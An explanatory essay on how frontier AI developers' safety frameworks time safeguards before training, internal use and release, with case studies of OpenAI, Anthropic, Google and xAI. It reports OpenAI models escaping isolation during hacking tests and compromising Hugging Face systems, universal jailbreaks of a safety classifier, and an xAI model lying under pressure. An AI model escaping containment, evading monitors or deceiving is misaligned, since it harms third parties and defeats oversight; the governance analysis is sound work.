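# Checking that AI safeguards were in place before training, internal use and release

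## Why companies promised to put safeguards in place first

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, a dozen companies that build or plan to build them have published safety frameworks, which are documents that set rules for what the company will do when a model becomes able to help cause a catastrophe. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

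The central promise in these documents is that certain safeguards will be in place before the company trains a dangerous model further, lets its own staff use it, or releases it to the public. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, monitoring what it does and cutting it off from the internet. They also include guarding the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model.

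For years it hardly mattered whether companies put safeguards in place first, because their models were too weak. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even without safeguards, its most advanced models had so far not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI expected this to change soon. A company can release a weak model and fix its faults as users report them. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, a fix may come too late, and one of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger is that its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

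### If-then rules

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. If a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability, then the company must have a particular set of safeguards. Each rule also has a gate, the moment by which those safeguards must be in place.

OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons has all of these parts. It applies if a model can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, real help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then secure the model to a set standard. It must also have safeguards against misuse working before "external deployment", its term for release.

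That is a High threshold, one of two levels in the framework. High capability significantly increases the existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability opens a new kind of route without ready precedent. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved. In OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High capability requires sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too. The detailed rules vary by type of danger.

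| Threshold in OpenAI's framework | What OpenAI must have | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Safeguards against misuse | Release |
| High, cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Release |
| High, cybersecurity | Safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself | Large-scale internal use |
| High, all three categories (the third is AI self-improvement) | Security controls | Development |
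| Critical, all three categories | Safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard; development halts until OpenAI has specified that standard | Development |

In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the Critical standard, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it had already imposed stricter security requirements on work with the model.

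Anthropic's early policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), by analogy with the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic promised not to deploy models at ASL-3, a level it had not yet reached, if world-class red-teamers (experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses) found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic pointed out that this went further than a promise to carry out red-teaming. A company can keep a promise to run a test whatever the test finds, so anyone checking Anthropic's stricter promise would also need to know the result.

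The policy also covered training. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said its most notable commitment was to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The higher levels concerned systems that nobody had built, so Anthropic compared the exercise to building an airplane in flight and left much for later, but it committed to writing the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3.

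### The three gates

The reason for putting safeguards in place before release depends on how a company releases the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the company can't recall the copies. Filters and monitors on the company's servers don't cover copies running elsewhere, and anyone who has a copy can retrain it to weaken its refusals. The company's last chance to act is therefore before publication. For this reason, OpenAI lists releasing an existing model's weights among the changes that can call for a new review, and when it plans to release weights, its testers should consider retraining the model as an attacker would.

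A company that keeps the weights and serves the model over the internet can still add a filter or switch the model off after release. But it cannot take back help the model has already given, and a malicious user can start in the first hour. Some safeguards only make sense if they run from the beginning. OpenAI, for instance, argues that monitoring can stop malicious users before they reach an unacceptable scale of harm. A monitor that starts a week after launch cannot provide that assurance for the first week, though it may still help to find out afterwards who did what.

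The other two gates, which come before release, are the start or continuation of training and the first internal use by the company's own staff or systems. They matter partly because a thief can steal the weights of a model that the company never meant to release. They also matter because developers let models run code and use tools during training and testing, and a model that is good at breaking into computers may do so then.

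In 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A few weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, based on retrospective tests, it believed the safeguards then running on its public products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but was not applying them during internal testing, and checking them only at release would not have revealed the problem.

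OpenAI responded by moving more of its requirements earlier. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not previously covered all training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the model Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it internally. By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its November account of its own practice, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has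 separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment, which correspond closely to the three gates.

### From pledges to law

The promises began as voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust, which leading developers made to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI (2023) was reporting on its progress by that October. A later OpenAI review, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, lists the system cards the company had published since signing. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

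Anthropic published its policy, the first company framework of this kind, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a scorecard that rated each model's risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was "high" or lower. Since the 2025 revision, "high" has described what the model can do, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. A "high" rating in a 2024 system card therefore doesn't mean the same thing as one in a 2026 card.

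Governments then asked the rest of the industry to make similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the commitments published in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen original signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, and more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a framework and set out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable before the next summit, in France in early 2025. If safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

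This promise is about as strong as one of its kind can be, and it covers development as well as release. But the company making it also largely decides when it applies. The signatories agreed to work with governments and others on the thresholds, although the law firm Freshfields' summary of the terms says the thresholds mark the risks that the company itself deems intolerable.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026. By then, legislators had used the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI rules, which give some of the promises legal force. In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements. Not all the voluntary promises got stronger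 over the same period. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause.

### Who knows the dates

Checking whether a company kept the promised order requires at least three dates: when the model reached the threshold, when the safeguards began to work, and when the company continued training the model, started using it internally or released it. Outsiders can usually see the release date, but they can't see when a training run continued or when staff first used a model unless the company tells them or someone leaks it.

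A small lapse at Anthropic shows how much more a company knows than outsiders do about whether it is keeping its promises. Its first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 it disclosed that the most recent round had finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged the risk minimal and said the delay had allowed better tests, which is plausible. But nobody outside the company could have noticed the delay, and they probably couldn't have noticed a delay of three months either.

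The date of crossing a threshold is harder still, because it is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better methods may bring out more. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. The company making the judgement also has an interest in the answer. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a threshold had been reached would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund describe this perverse incentive, which Anthropic gave as one reason for rewriting the policy.

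Astra is unusually well documented, but its chronology still comes from OpenAI. The company reported that it could not rule out Critical capability on 7 August 2026, that it restarted its large paused training run on 28 August after new safety requirements were in place, and that by 1 September it considered the model Critical and the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September. An outsider could confirm the release date by opening the product, but has only OpenAI's word for the state of the safeguards on 28 August.

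OpenAI's publication commitments do not require it to state when a given safeguard started working. The company promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category, its reasons for releasing a major model and, for models beyond the High threshold, information about the safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

Six kinds of check can supply some of the missing evidence. Internal approval lets a person or committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, examine the tests and safeguards before the company's leadership decides. Published safety reports, chiefly system cards, give everyone else the developer's account of the same evidence. Outside testers can try the model and its safeguards directly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot that brings assessors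 from four organisations into the company. A compliance audit examines whether a company followed its own rules. Anthropic has promised an annual third-party review of this kind for its main procedural commitments. Whistleblower channels let employees, who may have seen the dates at first hand, report a suspected breach. Regulators can compel a company to answer and penalise it for breaking its obligations, where a law gives them that power.

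## What "in place before" means, and how companies have read it

All six checks are ways of testing one claim, that a safeguard was in place before a model passed a gate. A company can make that claim in good faith while a critic with the same facts calls it false, because "in place" and "before" can each mean several things. The claim holds in full only if five conditions do:

1. The company assessed the model against the capability threshold early enough to act on the result.
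2. By the time of the gate, the company had specified the safeguard, switched it on and tested it.
3. The safeguard and the tests covered the version of the model that went through the gate, or one so similar that the results carry over.
4. The company has the date of the gate right.
5. The company did not change the standard in order to meet it.

Assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold can take weeks. OpenAI took more than three to conclude that Astra was Critical. A company that waits for certainty may move on to further training, internal use or release in the meantime, so OpenAI's framework promises that work on safeguards will start once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. Testing a safeguard also means little unless the company has decided beforehand what counts as a pass. OpenAI commits to choosing a measure of effectiveness and a minimum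 score for each safeguard.

No company can repeat every test for every small update. OpenAI allows itself to reuse safeguards across products. When it compresses or fine-tunes (trains a little further) a model below the High threshold, it also ordinarily skips new measures for the resulting model, unless it has reason to expect a jump in ability.

Standards also have to change as companies learn. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions would be sensible for any company changing its standards.

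### A timeline that passes and fails

Suppose a company has promised that if a model crosses the company's threshold for cyberattacks, a filter that blocks dangerous requests will be in place before the model is released. The company and dates in this example are fictional.

| Date | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Finds that version 1 of the model is above the threshold |
| 9 March | Switches on the filter, which records dangerous requests but doesn't yet block them |
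| 12 March | Finishes testing the filter on version 1 |
| 16 March | Completes further training, which produces version 2 |
| 18 March | Gives 500 customers a preview of version 2 |
| 20 March | Edits its framework to define "release" as general availability |
| 23 March | Sets the filter to block |
| 25 March | Opens version 2 to everyone and states that the safeguard was in place before release |

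The statement of 25 March is true if "release" means the public launch. By then the company had known for three weeks that it needed the filter, had tested it, and had been blocking dangerous requests for two days.

If "release" means the first use by outsiders, the statement is false, because for five days 500 customers had a model whose filter blocked nothing. The tests give it little support. The company ran them on version 1, with the filter in a mode it no longer used at launch. The company then edited the framework on 20 March, after the preview had begun, which changed whether the statement counted as true. It may have had an innocent reason for the edit, but anyone who first read the framework on 25 March would see nothing wrong.

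An outsider who knows only the launch date and the company's statement can't choose between these readings, but could do so in minutes with the filter's change log, the first customer's sign-up date and the old text of the framework. Real companies also release models as "previews" or "experiments", so this ambiguity arises in practice.

### Whether the rule applied to GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. But the model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's warning tests, which covered professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated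 network. It completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI could not rule out High capability, so it applied the High rules.

One of those rules concerns misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". In the neighbouring column of the same table, which describes the risk, OpenAI says that a model able to get round its sandboxes and monitors could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to track every other danger. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a serious cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguards column doesn't mention long-range autonomy.

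OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only asynchronously, meaning the monitor reviewed actions after the model had taken them. OpenAI conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use. It added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that readers might think High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex did.

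The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and California's SB 53, which since January had required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the criteria did not look ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

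The critics' reading fits the text better. A LessWrong post from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gave the same reading ten months before anything depended on it, though qualified with "probably". OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, since the safeguards address the risk in the next column, and that risk involves autonomy. But other parts of the framework make it harder to defend. A separate table lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category, so the cybersecurity rule would add little if it also depended on autonomy. OpenAI also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments it may use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. The natural place to argue that a model can't act alone is therefore in the Safeguards Report, and a lack of autonomy is not an obvious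 reason to go without one.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, it still had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. In tests by the security lab Irregular, however, the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which covers multi-stage attacks.

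In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for treating the model as High in cybersecurity when it could not rule that rating out. He also asked why the company had not done the same for autonomy, which is a harder question for OpenAI to answer than the one about wording.

Much of the public argument was about the release on 5 February, but the rule applies from the start of large-scale internal use, which OpenAI does not date in the system card. Its staff were certainly using the model before the release, since OpenAI said at launch, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that the Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's own training. Outsiders also can't tell whether one team's use counts as large-scale.

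The dispute returned in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models had reportedly operated on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". After the incident, OpenAI could no longer rely on its February argument for the newer models, though the incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

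### Which model was behind Deep Think

Companies often test a slightly different model from the one they release. For GPT-5.3-Codex, red-teamers spent 3,526 hours attacking the Safety Reasoner, a second model that judges whether a request or answer is too dangerous. During those tests, the Safety Reasoner was guarding two older models, GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI disclosed this and judged that the newer model would probably not change the results significantly.

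Some evidence suggests that it was right. The red-teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a safeguard on many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute then tested the Safety Reasoner on GPT-5.3-Codex itself and developed another in about ten hours. Both rounds showed that a skilled attacker could beat this layer. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that its other layers, such as account monitoring, made the remaining risk acceptable. Testing a safeguard before the gate therefore does not by itself show that the safeguard works.

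Google gave outsiders much less information when it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning, on 12 February 2026. Gallagher gives the Midas Project's account in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

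The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that users therefore had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

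That inference is plausible but unproven. A reasoning mode can raise a model's score by using more computing time on each answer, so a large jump doesn't by itself show that the model is new. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't measure whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. But Google's rule depends on an increase in performance, whatever the cause, and a score that more than doubled is hard to call immaterial. If the extra computing time produced the gain, Google's first reply would be accurate about the model but wouldn't answer the question about the rule.

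Google's second reply may be a complete defence. If Google finished adequate evaluations of the updated system before 12 February, it did things in the order it promised and only failed to publish the evidence. To show this, it would need to disclose which version it tested, when it finished and what it found. The deadline for evaluating Gemini 3.1 Pro also depends on whether Deep Think ran on it. If it did, outsiders first used that model on 12 February, a week before its official release, and evaluations that Google finished in between would have come too late.

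### xAI's 50% limit

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made an unusually easy promise to check. Its Risk Management Framework for "AI models such as Grok" (xAI, 2025) made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then explicitly contradicts it.

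The framework is dated 20 August. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days later, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI ran this test on the final version before release, so the only question is whether the limit covered the product.

xAI's explanation was that it had built the model for coding and didn't expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since this taught the model to answer every question that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. Gallagher describes xAI as arguing that the threshold didn't apply. The model card is odder than that, because xAI never mentions the threshold in it. It also acknowledges that people can use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general chat model, and gives this as its reason for running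 most of the same tests as for Grok 4.

xAI had a reasonable case that the model was less dangerous than Grok 4, which had scored higher on every test of hazardous biological, chemical and cyber ability. But its limit contained no exception for weaker models or for coding. Gallagher argues that an exception for coding would be backwards anyway, because a model that takes actions on a computer arguably poses a greater risk of escaping control than one that only talks.

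xAI (2025) repeated the limit in its next framework, in December, and again made no exception for coding models. By then another problem had appeared. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for a different xAI model, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning switched on and 63% with it off. The same model thus meets the limit in one setting and misses it in the other. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) described results on "a modified version of the MASK dataset", which makes it harder to compare them with a limit that xAI had set for the original test.

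It is doubtful that any of this matters much for safety. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. The breach is better evidence about the company than about the model, because xAI set itself a numerical limit, missed it by more than 20 percentage points within a week, and released the model.

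### Anthropic's changes to its own policy

Anthropic changed the standard itself twice. It first did so on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. To protect the model's weights from theft, the earlier ASL-3 text required Anthropic's security to withstand attackers including criminal hackers, corporate spies and the company's own employees. The new text excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

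Anthropic called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the company had weakened the standard at the last minute, and that outsiders could not tell how many employees it no longer covered. The exclusion is defensible, since stopping people who need access for their work is among the hardest problems in security. But Anthropic did not need to make the change before the launch unless it could not yet show that its weights were safe from such insiders, in which case Claude Opus 4 would have missed the standard that had applied nine days before its release.

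The second change was larger and more public. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, on the perverse incentive this commitment created: "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

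If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, a milder rule may produce more honest assessments, but the company would then have to do less in response to them.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024. They argued that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing providers who pay for training would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. Gallagher largely accepts Kaplan's diagnosis, concludes that the old requirements failed because they bound only Anthropic, and proposes imposing substantive standards on every developer. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework, but asks it to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" unilaterally.

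Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic could break a promise in its better-known policy without violating the framework that California enforces, and anyone who asks whether Anthropic followed its rules has to specify which document they mean.

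## Internal bodies that approve training and release

The large AI developers have internal bodies that either approve training, internal use and release or advise the people who do. These reviewers see more of the evidence than any outsider, and see it while the company can still change its plans. How much outsiders should rely on their approval depends on who appoints the reviewers, who can overrule them and what they write down.

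### How OpenAI decides

At OpenAI, the main reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from different departments. The steps below come from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but the 2025 text still seems to be the latest published version. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to its announcement of the 2025 version.

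1. Staff run automated tests on the model. OpenAI has chosen in advance the scores that suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts or a laboratory study.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each one with safeguards, and set out how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and where the evidence is weak.
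4. The SAG judges whether the safeguards are enough. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports from management. The board can reverse it.

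OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair for renewable one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the SAG has no power to "filibuster". There is a case for this rule, since a committee that could block everything by failing to meet would be a poor safeguard too. But the rule lets a chief executive release a model over the SAG's objection, or without hearing from the group.

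Only the board can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places the Safety and Security Committee within the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for whatever it needs, but releases don't require its consent, so its power depends on finding out in time to act.

The review requirements are also much stricter for release than for training. The SAG must review every release that the framework covers, as well as major agents that only OpenAI's staff use. During development, OpenAI selects a version of the model for review only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, and the SAG decides when to request deeper tests of a model that may be nearing Critical. So an outsider who knows that the SAG approved a release can't infer that it also approved the training.

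Even for release, approval doesn't fully establish that the safeguards were in place. OpenAI describes the Safeguards Report as information on "planned safeguards", though it also tells the SAG to consider "the safeguards in place". If the SAG approves a plan, someone still has to confirm that engineers carried it out before launch.

### What OpenAI writes down

OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG and the group's decisions and reasoning. Any employee can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The Frontier Governance Framework adds a written justification for accepting a model's risk, including foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

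These records could settle much of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI relied partly on the SAG's view that the model lacked long-range autonomy. That view carried weight inside the company because the framework makes the SAG the final judge of whether an ambiguous case is covered. If the SAG recorded its conclusion before staff began using the model on a large scale, rather than only after the Midas Project complained, the record would be much stronger evidence for OpenAI's claim that it applied the rule as it understood it. OpenAI has not promised to publish such records or to include particular dates in them.

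Another, smaller gap is that the promise in the Preparedness Framework covers the SAG's reasoning but does not mention a record when leadership decides without the group. The written justification in the newer document should fill this gap, at least for the models it covers.

The SAG also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had likewise described responsibility as divided by subject among senior staff, so the two accounts differ mainly on whether a team still exists.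 Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had a complete overview. That would matter for the SAG, because two specialists may each miss a danger that combines hacking with autonomy. But if all the specialists report to one executive, she may well have that overview herself. In that case the SAG depends heavily on one line of management for its information.

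### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has given the decision to two people. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force until February 2026, staff wrote capability and safeguards reports much like those at OpenAI, which credits Anthropic's policy as the model for its own. The reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy, interprets it and receives employees' reports of violations. If they decided to proceed with training or release, they had to share their decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the company went ahead.

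The Trust is a group of people with no shares in Anthropic, set up with the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. It had no vote on individual models under this procedure. But the requirement to tell the board and the Trust before going ahead is useful to anyone checking the order of events, because it gives people outside management a document while they could still object, and they would know if it arrived late.

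Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is less independent than the title might suggest. The first two people in the role, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders of the company. A co-founder has the standing to tell the chief executive to wait, which a compliance manager may lack, but also has a lot to lose if the company falls behind its competitors.

Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Trust. If the company followed this procedure in May 2025, its directors approved the last-minute narrowing of the security standard. Their approval would make the change legitimate under the company's own rules, but it would not assure outsiders that the new standard was as good as the old one.

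Under the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of its deployed models, and has rules for updating them when an individual model changes the overall assessment. A report covering many models may give a better account of the total danger, but it is less useful for establishing what the company knew about a particular model when it approved that model.

In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Trust regular briefings and a say in the outside review of Risk Reports, but no veto over releases. Earlier that month, Anthropic had clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy didn't require it. Because the old commitment to pause is gone, more now depends on the judgement of whoever would make that decision.

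Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides the work among several councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches an early-warning level, a response plan goes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Google's examples were DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If the model has reached a capability threshold, the appropriate body must also find the safety case adequate before the model becomes generally available. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

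Google's arrangement is stronger on paper than OpenAI's, because the council gives approval and not just advice. But Google did not explain who sits on the councils, which council handles a given model, or whether a senior executive can overrule them. The rule also referred to general availability, so Google could release a preview before getting approval. Google has since revised the framework, so these details may have changed.

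| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text described | April 2025 | Version 2.2, with the Trust's 2026 powers | February 2025 |
| Reviewer | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | One or more councils |
| Who appoints the reviewer | Leadership | Anthropic, from its own staff | Not stated |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | The same two people | The appropriate council |
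| Who can overrule | Board | Board, most of which the Trust can choose | Not stated |
| Internal record | Both reports, the SAG's reasoning, justification for accepting risk | Both reports, shared with the board and Trust before proceeding | Response plan and safety case |

### Approval skipped, rushed and reviewed afterwards

An internal check can fail simply because nobody asks the reviewers. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. Microsoft ran a test in India in 2022, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had been told that the company put an unreleased version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine for it without the board's approval, the New York Times reported in June 2024.

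Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed this beforehand, though it approved it later. The harm was probably small, since the tests were limited and GPT-4 was far weaker than the models of 2026. For an outsider, it is more worrying that Microsoft's first public answer was wrong and that a former employee had to raise the matter.

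OpenAI's own directors learned of the skipped approval only when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a board meeting, Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Around the same time, the directors had heard that the joint safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documentation and found approval for only one. The error came to light because there was a written record and someone with the authority to see it asked for it.

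OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an example of approval under pressure. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its new tests for catastrophic risk into about a week. According to the newspaper's sources, members of the safety team felt pressed to meet a launch date that leadership had already set, and staff received invitations to a launch party before testing began. A member of the Preparedness team conceded that this was not the best way to do it. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

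OpenAI kept to the formal order by testing GPT-4o before releasing it, but an assessment should also come early enough to act on. A bad result that week would have required someone to cancel a launch that the whole company was expecting. Nobody had to, because OpenAI rated the model below the level that would have blocked its release. The April 2025 framework sets no minimum interval between the Capabilities Report and the release, so the same thing could happen again without breaking a rule.

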